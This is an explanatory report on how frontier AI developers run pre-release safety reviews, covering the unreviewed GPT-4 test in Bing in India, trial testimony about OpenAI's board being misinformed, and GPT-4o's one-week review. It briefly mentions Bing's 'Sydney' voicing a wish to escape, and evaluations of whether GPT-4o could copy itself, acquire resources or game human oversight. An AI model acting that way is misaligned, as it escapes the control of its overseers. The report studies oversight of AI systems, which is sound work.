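# Compressed and bypassed safety reviews at frontier AI developers, and how staff reacted

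## What is a safety review, and who can hold up a release?

A safety review is the testing a company does on a new AI model and the decision it then makes about whether to release it. These reviews take place mainly at frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI that train models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the same abilities may also help someone break into a network or make a weapon. Since 2023, the leading developers have promised governments to check for these dangers before major releases. Journalists and former employees have reported releases in which the review was too short or did not happen in time, including an early test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in India.

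For most of this history, the developers wrote the rules, ran the tests and judged the results themselves. The standard for judging any one case is therefore usually the company's own documents.

### From training to release

Developers save versions of a model, known as checkpoints, during training, and keep adjusting the model so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The version that testers had in March may differ from the one that users get in May, so a company's claim that it "tested the model" may refer to an earlier version than the one it released.

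Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model can help with serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first written policy on catastrophic risks, gives examples. In one, trained biologists attempt a weapons-related task with a search engine alone and with a search engine plus the model, and the risk counts as low if the model doesn't improve their success rate. In another, people enter a hacking contest with and without ChatGPT's help. These trials need recruits and graders, so they are harder to fit into a few days than a test a computer can run and score overnight.

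OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on each model with and without its safeguards. For the version without safeguards, staff might first fine-tune the model (train it further) for the misuse they were worried about, to see the worst known case. Staff would then grade the risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; persuasion; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and the model's ability to act and sustain itself without human direction.

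Red teaming is less orderly, with people deliberately trying to make the model behave harmfully by whatever route they can think of. Microsoft (2023), in a paper for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, explained that its testers go through several rounds because a prompt that produces no bad answer once may produce one the next time. They also test both the model alone and the product around it, since some failures get past the product's filters.

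Developers give part of this work to outsiders. OpenAI (2024) said that more than 70 external experts helped to assess its GPT-4o model. In an entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company gave a figure of more than 100 and said they had access for several months to snapshots from different stages of training. This gave them time for testing, but we can't tell from it how long anyone had with the version that shipped. For Gemini 3, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists early access for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and assessments by Apollo Research and other independent firms.

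Outside testers of this kind have only an advisory role. Even the government-backed AI Security Institute stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". In November 2026 OpenAI began bringing assessors from four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, into a secure environment on its own site, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors can see the company's safeguards and monitoring more closely than testers who have access only to a model.

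After the tests, staff write up the results in an internal report, which someone with authority uses to decide whether to release the model. The company then publishes a separate document called a model card (OpenAI calls it a system card), which describes the model, its safety tests and its known risks. Outsiders normally see only the card.

Developers also now use models before releasing them publicly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a separate stage for deployment inside the company, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring, before any external deployment.

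### Who advises and who decides

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) is a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021, well before any government asked for them. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and the board must review any model that crosses one before its first release or "downstream deployment", which in practice means its use in a further product. Teams prepare files for the board on the risks they found, how they measured them and what they did about them. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

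Microsoft then runs a second review on its own, of how the model behaves inside a Microsoft product. The two reviews cover different things, so a product team's testing of its chatbot, however extensive, does not replace the joint board's review. Microsoft describes the documents that go to the board, but does not say who sits on it, how it votes or what happens if the two companies disagree.

OpenAI's December 2023 framework was more explicit about the chain of command. A Preparedness team runs the evaluations, keeps a scorecard of risk levels and sends a monthly report upward. A Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designated delegate makes the decision. The board of directors receives the documents and may reverse the decision.

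The advisory group can therefore object to a release but cannot hold one up. OpenAI said explicitly that the leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, in consultation with the board.

Under the framework, OpenAI may deploy a model only if its risk, with safeguards in place, scores "medium" or lower. This rule could block a release, but the score comes from the same chain of command. In OpenAI's own worked scenario, staff rate a new model "high" for persuasion, the advisory group's chair accepts the evidence, and the leadership then agrees with the rating and with the plan to reduce the risk. An executive determined to launch could do so without breaking the rule by disputing the rating, and only the board could then correct the decision.

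The framework also sets no minimum period for testing, although it does cover how often to test. OpenAI committed to repeating its evaluations as often as needed, including whenever a model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind it, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. The company did foresee that commercial pressure might distort a review. It planned audits by independent third parties and safety drills at least once a year, partly to test its responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

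OpenAI has since revised the arrangement, but its leadership still makes the final decision. The 2025 version, announced in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, reduces the scale to two thresholds, High and Critical, and allows the advisory group to recommend anything from approval to further evaluation or stronger protections. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that the research leads for each subject report to its head of safety. Both sides agree that the leads for biology and cybersecurity do so, but they disagree about whether a team still exists. By then the company was also rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

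Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May and aimed to have it working by early 2025. The framework is based on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind planned to run early-warning tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with enough margin to catch a model before it reached such a level. If a model got close before the protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or else add other measures such as more precise tests. The document does not name a person or committee to make this decision.

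According to Google's 2026 progress report, a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires an assessment of critical capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment. If a model has reached one of the framework's risk levels, it cannot be released until "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. A footnote makes an exception for low-risk deployments, such as to a small number of trusted testers, if the same unnamed function agrees. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company. That criticism seems fair, because the framework does not identify who must approve a release, so an outsider could not use it to check whether the right people had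 approved a given model.

Such policies have become common. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies whose policies include some provision for accountability.

### What the companies promised in public

A company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, but promises to governments are somewhat harder to take back. Most later complaints refer back to two sets of these promises.

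The earlier set is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of voluntary commitments that several companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, made in July 2023. The companies committed to internal and external red teaming for all major public releases of new models within scope, with attention to areas such as weapons, cyber capabilities and self-replication. They also committed to publishing a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.

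The text sets no deadline for the report, so a company that publishes one a month after launch can argue that it has kept its word, although a report on "fitness for deployment" is most useful before or at deployment. The commitments also cover only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, they cover nearly every major model released since then, but if it means the day of each release, they exclude a model that only equals its rivals.

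The second set dates from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where the UK Government announced that 16 companies had signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

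The Seoul text is looser on publication than on testing. The companies affirm that they will publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. They also promise to be transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The text again sets no deadline for publishing a model's report.

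Neither text specifies how long a review should last. OpenAI alone came closest to a promise on the day of the Seoul announcement, when it recognised a need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches", but it didn't specify a number of days. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, though California and the European Union have since added legal duties, which OpenAI (2026) addresses in a separate governance framework.

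### Bypassed, compressed and late

Reports of "rushed" or "skipped" safety work often run together three different events.

A bypassed review is a required review that had not taken place when the model reached users. Suppose a company's rules require a review board to approve any model before outsiders use it. On Monday a product team releases a model to 1% of customers in one country, and on Thursday the board meets, finds nothing wrong and approves it. The review was still bypassed on Monday, even if the engineers' own tests were good and the board later approved the model. Showing that a review was bypassed requires the date of first use, the date of the review and a rule that applied to that release. The rule is likely to be the disputed part, because a company can cite thresholds or exceptions for small trials to argue that no review was due.

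A compressed review takes place, but in much less time than earlier reviews took or than the company's own staff thought right. Suppose a developer spent ten weeks reviewing its previous model, then announces a launch date that leaves eight days for the next one. Staff work through the weekend and finish every test on the list, the committee signs off, and the model card appears on launch day. The company has broken no written rule. Showing that the review was compressed therefore requires a comparison, which usually depends on insiders because developers seldom publish their testing timelines. A shorter review is not always worse, since staff may have automated the slow parts, or the new model may differ little from one they have already examined.

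Late documentation means the safety report comes out after the model is in use. Suppose a committee approves a model on 1 March after six weeks of testing, and the developer releases it to customers the next day but doesn't publish the model card until mid-April. Anyone can identify the delay by comparing the public release dates of the model and the model card.

That makes lateness the easiest of the three to prove, but it doesn't show that a review was rushed or skipped. A company that hasn't published a card may have reviewed the model thoroughly, hurriedly or not at all, and outsiders have little means of telling which until the card appears. This is a good reason to object to the delay. A card that arrives on time doesn't show whether the testers had long enough either. If staff complain that they had only a week, that implies a review did happen, so the complaint is, if anything, evidence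 against the claim that the company bypassed it. A single release can involve more than one of these failures, but each needs its own evidence.

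## What happened when GPT-4 was tested in Bing in India?

In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), its joint review body with OpenAI, had approved the model. GPT-4 was the most capable model OpenAI had built, and the company did not announce it until March 2023. The episode is one of the clearest reported cases of a bypassed review, though its direct consequences seem to have been small. Critics have mostly objected to the precedent and the silence around the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about it, and Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4.

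### The test and Microsoft's change of answer

OpenAI shared GPT-4 with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft began working out how to build it into its search engine. The "new Bing" launched in February 2023, but only a limited set of users could try it then (Fortune, 2023). The Indian test took place between these dates, when GPT-4 was, according to Windows Central, still unreleased.

Outsiders learned of this about a year and a half later, in June 2024, when The New York Times published an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He said Microsoft had tested the model in India without the DSB's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had.

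Microsoft's confirmation is better evidence than Kokotajlo's original account. Kokotajlo had worked for OpenAI and was describing another company's product trial, so he could have been wrong about which model Microsoft used. Microsoft could check, and it gained nothing by conceding the point. Its mistaken denial is harder to interpret. A charitable explanation is that whoever drafted the reply didn't know which model Bing had been running in India. That would still be awkward for Microsoft, because its review is supposed to happen before a model's first use, which requires someone to know that the use is planned.

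Other accounts of the missing approval come from OpenAI's side. In 2025 Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published an excerpt from her book about OpenAI, based on insiders' accounts. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that excerpt, Microsoft ran the test without the joint committee's approval. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, discussed the episode in court in May 2026.

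The Bing team may not have realised that a limited trial needed approval. The rule that Microsoft set out in October 2023 would seem to require approval before putting an unreleased model in front of Bing users. But Microsoft wrote that account the year after the test, and the two companies may have had a looser understanding in 2022. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, gave some support to this idea in testimony that Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) logged for The Verge. She described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which implies that they were fairly slapdash at first. If the team did misunderstand, the cause was carelessness rather than defiance, but the model still reached users before the review.

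Microsoft's 2023 statement that the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 could be true even if the board did not review the Indian test, because the review could have taken place in early 2023, before the wider launch.

According to TechCrunch, Campbell told the court that the model posed no great risk but that the precedent mattered. The purpose of a safety review is to check the expectation that a model is harmless. People who skip a review usually have that expectation, and they are often right, but a team that can skip the review whenever it feels confident will also skip it when its confidence is misplaced. The objection applies more strongly to later models than to GPT-4, since they can do more damage.

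### Complaints about "Sydney"

Some retellings include vivid evidence from Indian users, but most of it is weaker than it looks. "Sydney" was Microsoft's code name for its chatbot. The name became famous in February 2023, when New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot's replies included a wish to escape the search engine and declarations of love for him. Soon afterwards, Fortune reported that users in India appeared to have come across Sydney months earlier. Some of their complaints date from November 2022.

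The complaints about a rude chatbot in Bing in November 2022 may not have been about GPT-4, although the country, product and season all match the GPT-4 test. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India "based on earlier models" in late 2020, so the users who complained could have been using one of those models. The chatbot's name doesn't identify the model, because Microsoft had been using that name for several years. Its behaviour doesn't either, since older models could also produce strange and hostile text. Only Microsoft's records of which users got which model, and when, could settle the matter.

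The statement to Semafor doesn't rule out tests of GPT-4, because it gives only the date the tests began and the kind of model used at first, not what Bing was running in India two years later. Microsoft later confirmed that GPT-4 was tested there too, though a reader in February 2023 could easily have concluded that all the Indian testing used older models. The November complaints can't safely be attributed to either GPT-4 or the older models.

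The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, treats the Indian test and the February 2023 preview as one event, describing the test as GPT-4 "in the form of Sydney". He argues that the breach was serious because the results ended up in the training data of later models and so plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs. Developers do train models on internet text, which now includes a great deal about Sydney. But the conversation that put Sydney on the front page came from the preview, so his worry, if sound, applies mostly to that launch and much less to the unreviewed test a few months earlier.

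### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's board of directors is separate from the DSB. In 2022 it was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss Altman, the chief executive. The directors did not review models themselves, and the Preparedness Framework did not yet exist, so they depended heavily on what Altman chose to tell them.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the test in India, where people outside the company were already using the model.

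The Indian test put a model in front of users without a required review, whereas the story of the enhancements concerns a false report to the directors. It would be a bypassed review only if OpenAI or Microsoft had released the two unapproved enhancements to users, and neither summary of Hagey's excerpt says that they did. Altman may have made the error innocently, for instance by confusing approvals the committee had given with ones he expected shortly. Still, his claim that the enhancements were approved could be checked, and Toner found that it was wrong.

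The summaries also differ on who was responsible for the test. thezvi writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* attributes the test to Microsoft and faults Altman for not telling the directors. The second, narrower account seems safer, because Microsoft ran Bing and neither account gives the date Altman learned of the test or explains how he could have prevented it.

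Altman's silence about India fits with what former directors have said about the same months. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this in a video deposition played in court in May 2026. According to Robertson and colleagues, she added that she hadn't been surprised, because she was used to the directors "not being very informed about things". She said this led her to believe Altman was not motivated to help them oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern about the launch. Zilis was close to Musk and was represented by his lawyers, but Toner had no such tie, and their accounts agree.

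ChatGPT ran on an older model when it launched in November 2022, so this testimony isn't directly about the review of GPT-4. But it does make it less likely that the Indian test was a single item Altman forgot to mention, because the directors were hearing about major events late or from other people.

The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with them, and reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The Indian test was at most one of several reasons for the dismissal. Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" rather than any one action, and the summaries of Hagey's reporting list other grievances, including Altman's undisclosed ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. thezvi argues that the dismissal was a response to ordinary misconduct by a chief executive and had nothing to do with AI safety. That is probably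 right about the motive, but the two subjects overlapped, because the directors could not get straight answers about several things, including whether the safety reviews had happened.

### The evidence in Musk v. Altman

Much of this came out in sworn testimony in a lawsuit about something else. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk's lawyers called witnesses on safety and on Altman's honesty to try to show that Altman had neglected the mission and misled people.

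Campbell gave evidence on 7 May. Besides describing the Indian test, she said the company had become less interested in research and more interested in products. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that she had also worried about the directors who joined after Altman's return, because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. This matters for oversight because Toner had found the error about the enhancements by checking for herself, and a director with less safety background might not think to do so.

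OpenAI's lawyers focused on whether Campbell's testimony was relevant. One asked whether she had any idea how she had ended up in the courtroom, then withdrew the question after an objection. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also doubted her relevance, noting that Campbell was neither a director nor an executive and had not witnessed decisions that bore on Musk's donations. This is a fair objection to Musk's case, but it has little bearing on whether the Indian test happened, which Microsoft had already confirmed. It does suggest some caution about how much Campbell could know first-hand about the decisions behind the test.

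On the same day, the jury watched a deposition by Tasha McCauley, who had been a director from 2018 until November 2023. She had thought of OpenAI as "structured to resist pressure from investors", but the structure only worked if the leadership kept the directors informed. She said that they "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that they were hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. This last claim is the broadest, because it would extend the problem from one executive to the staff who prepare and report on safety work, but it is also the least supported. Piedmont Exedra's report does not link the copying to any particular review, and McCauley was passing on what the directors had heard. She had also voted to dismiss Altman, so she had an interest in justifying that decision.

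### The model that Murati sent to the board

The most specific testimony about the DSB came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In a deposition that the court played on 6 May, she said Altman had told her that the company's legal department had decided a later GPT model did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether she understood him to be telling the truth, she answered "No".

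According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, Altman told Murati that the model did not need to go through the board. She checked this with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". She doubted Altman and, to be safe, made sure that the board reviewed the model. By her account, nobody bypassed this review.

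Other versions of the story end differently. The details match an incident in Hagey's excerpt, which identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. thezvi, drawing on the excerpt, calls the "decision not to go through the safety board" "not crazy" and instead criticizes the lie about the lawyers. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one.

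Murati's version deserves more weight than either of these. She took part in the conversation, arranged the review, and was speaking under oath. Molo was arguing a case, and a witness whose testimony helped his side contradicted him on this point. Both versions could be true if the DSB reviewed the model only after its release, but nothing in Peters' account of her testimony suggests that.

The jury nonetheless heard Molo's version a second time, from an expert. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, gave his opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume. Piedmont Exedra reported his view that a nonprofit's board could not accept a model being released without a safety review and with a false statement that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. This is close to Campbell's argument about precedent, and it is a reasonable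 account of what directors owe a nonprofit. But Schizer was assuming the facts, so his testimony adds no evidence that the review was missing.

Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes a Business Insider article that referred to stories of OpenAI "launching products without the proper safety reviews". The plural "products" is hard to justify from the testimony described here. Microsoft bypassed review for the Indian test. The directors' complaint about ChatGPT was that nobody had told them of the launch. If Murati is right, GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB.

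One reason to doubt Murati's account of what Altman said is that she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and so has some interest in damaging him. But she did not testify like someone trying to bring him down. She said that her criticism was "completely management related", and Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to explain why they had dismissed him. Her broader complaint was that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, as in the exchange about the legal department.

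The story has less corroboration than the number of retellings suggests. Hagey's account, the deposition and a memo by Ilya Sutskever may all rely on Murati. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and director, wrote the 52-page memo for the board and accused Altman in it of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of its evidence consisted of screenshots from Murati's own messages, according to thezvi, who also presumes that she was a source for Hagey's article. Kwon would be the independent witness. In Hagey's account, he denies saying what Altman attributed to him, and since he is still a senior executive at OpenAI, he had little to gain by contradicting his chief executive.

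If the conversation went as Murati described it, the review went ahead because one executive was suspicious enough to check and senior enough to insist. A more junior employee would probably have taken the chief executive's word that the lawyers had exempted the model. The DSB could not have helped, because it can only review models that people send to it.

### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman took the stand the following week, and Musk's lawyers confronted him with the accusations of lying, as Ars Technica reported in *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). In a brief, Altman's lawyers accused Molo of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in the cross-examination, according to Tech Brew. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, citing Musk's early push for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. OpenAI maintained that the lawsuit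 was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of xAI, Bloomberg Government reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When The Verge asked Altman why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that this was a better question for them.

These replies concern Musk's motives and the fairness of the questioning. They may well be justified, and Musk did stand to benefit from a weaker OpenAI, but a witness who helps a self-interested plaintiff can still be accurate. None of the replies gives a different account of the conversation about the legal department, the two enhancements that lacked approval, or why Altman did not mention the Indian test. "Unsubstantiated" is also a poor description of Murati's evidence, since she gave it under oath and named the colleague she had checked with.

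The jury did not decide whether Murati, Toner or McCauley had been right or wrong. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, it found that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The legal time limit was two to three years, depending on the claim. The verdict was a clear win for Altman and OpenAI. It ended a case worth up to $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury would have been deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and it could have done that without settling who approved GPT-4 for use in India.

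## Was one week enough to test GPT-4o?

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week before launching it on 13 May 2024. The model, which handles text, images and sound, went straight into ChatGPT. A week was probably enough to find that the model was well below OpenAI's limits for release. But some staff thought it was a bad way to run a review, and a company representative partly agreed. Families suing OpenAI over the deaths of ChatGPT users now cite the one-week review, although its tests had little to do with the harms the families describe.

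### The week before the launch

Most of what outsiders know comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet the May launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. Before testing began, the company invited employees to a launch party. Employees complained about the schedule, but the testers still had to fit the evaluations into one week. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. All three asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

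OpenAI replied through a spokesperson, Lindsey Held, and a representative of the Preparedness team who spoke anonymously. The representative said he had realised the timing would be tight and had raised it with the leadership in April. He and the leaders, including Mira Murati, agreed that if a result was alarming, OpenAI would launch an older version of GPT-4o instead, which the team had finished testing.

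A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so it could start testing as soon as the final model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited. The representative said that a week had been enough to complete the tests and that he didn't think the team had "skirted" them. He conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and described the team's reaction afterwards as "Let's not do it again."

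Held said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. OpenAI had already promised more time in its Seoul statement, eight days after the launch, but it described this as preparation for its next frontier model and did not mention any trouble with GPT-4o.

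Both accounts could be true. The testers could have finished every test on the list, as the representative said, even if the launch date determined how long they had, as the critics said. Both sides agree that the tests took one week and that the week was uncomfortable. According to the Post, the employees who objected expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company was treating its new protocol, the Preparedness Framework, as an afterthought. OpenAI had published the framework five months earlier, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it.

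The fallback plan is the best part of OpenAI's defence. A bad test result can stop a launch, which gives everyone involved a reason to interpret an unclear result favourably. Because OpenAI had a tested version in reserve, a bad result would only have meant launching without the latest improvements. The plan also makes the party look less damning, since some version of GPT-4o was going to launch either way.

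But the plan depended on the team recognising an alarming result by the end of the week. An ambiguous result takes longer to interpret, because staff may need to repeat a test or argue about what it means, and the advisory group already knew it would have little time for this. The representative also didn't mention delaying the launch as an option.

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice feature, which users wanted, and then held it back for several months while testing continued. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* treats this delay as another sign of the rush, but it looks more like evidence of caution.

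### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI published its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. This was late, although the company's promise to the White House to publish such reports had no deadline. According to the card, OpenAI ran its Preparedness evaluations throughout the model's development, "including a final sweep before model launch". The final sweep presumably took place in the week that the Post described. If so, the testers had more than a week with GPT-4o in some form, but perhaps only a week with the version that OpenAI was about to release. The card doesn't give the date of the sweep or identify which checkpoint produced each score.

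| Area | Main tests | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking contests, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, 0% of collegiate tasks and 1% of professional tasks | Low |
| Biological threats | Experts and novices answered questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a research version that did not refuse | Too little help to reach OpenAI's "medium" threshold | Low |
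| Persuasion (text) | GPT-4o's articles and chatbots against articles by professional writers, on political topics | No more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons | Borderline medium |
| Autonomy | Tasks involved in copying itself and acquiring resources, over 100 trials | 0% success, though it completed some of the steps | Low |

The Safety Advisory Group recommended these ratings. A model's overall rating is its highest in any area, so GPT-4o was rated medium, which was still low enough for release.

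The cybersecurity and autonomy scores support the claim that a week was enough, since a model that fails all 100 trials doesn't need another month of analysis. The independent evaluator METR later ran GPT-4o on 86 longer tasks and found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests whether models might game human oversight, judged that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of doing so with catastrophic results.

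Both organisations did this work after the text version had launched, so they could confirm OpenAI's decision but not influence it. Zach Stein-Perlman made this complaint in a commentary also titled *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), calling the outside tests "better than nothing" but much less useful than tests before deployment. He also wrote that he had seen no mention of fine-tuning, the framework's method of looking for a model's worst case. This second criticism is too strong for OpenAI's own tests, since the company reports "custom training where relevant" and built a special version for the biology trial. It applies more to Apollo, which used basic agents and made only a modest effort to draw out the model's capabilities.

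Some of the work in the card can't have fitted into one week. To test the voice version's effect on political preferences, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and checked a week later whether the effect had lasted. The team must have started that study earlier or finished it after the May launch. Finishing it later would have been acceptable because the voice feature was not yet out. The card also leaves gaps in one of the framework's four areas, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it reports only biological tests.

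External red teaming ran much longer, from early March to late June. Ten people tested early checkpoints, and then 30 tested versions with some safeguards. In another phase, 65 people tested later checkpoints and release candidates. In the last phase, 65 people tested final candidates through the iPhone app's voice mode. OpenAI doesn't say which phases came before 13 May. It says the card concentrates on speech, although most people were using text in May. For the other capabilities, OpenAI reports in a footnote that it evaluated text and images and found no risks beyond those in its earlier GPT-4 cards.

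### How the week entered the lawsuits

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that GPT-4o made itself his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from turning to his family. According to Fortune (2025), their lawyer said the case would put on trial whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version to market.

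The family's *First Amended Complaint* has a section headed "The Seven-Day Safety Review That Failed Adam". In it, the Raines allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward from later in the year to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model the next day. They allege that this compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

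Much of this section of the complaint draws on the Post's report, but it goes further in several places. The newspaper reported that "leaders" had set a May date and that employees had complained. It did not report that Altman had personally rejected a request for more time, that the tests had originally been given months, or that Google's event was the reason for the date. The complaint also calls the person who said "We basically failed" an OpenAI employee, while the Post described that person only as someone familiar with the matter. The Raines' lawyers may have other evidence for these points, but the complaint makes its claims about events outside the family's own knowledge "upon information and belief", and no court has tested them yet.

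The complaint is also selective about the company's side. It quotes the Preparedness representative's admissions but not his statement that a week was sufficient, and it does not mention the fallback plan. It accurately quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February 2024, so he could not have been describing the final tests of GPT-4o from the inside.

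Later plaintiffs have repeated the passage. Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025 (TechRepublic, *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis*, 2025). Two complaints from June 2026, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), use almost the same words to claim that OpenAI squeezed months of testing into one week. Both also quote the safety researcher Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch. On its page about another case, over the death of Joshua Enneking, Tech Justice Law accuses OpenAI of "bypassing meaningful safety testing". The Post's sources described a compressed review, not a bypassed one, and repeating the claim in more complaints adds no evidence for it.

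OpenAI answered the Raines in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also pointed to risk factors that he had said went back years before he used ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

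OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product, according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, and it invoked Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what others post. It further stated that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release. This last claim could be true even if the Preparedness tests took only a week, because those tests did not cover mental health.

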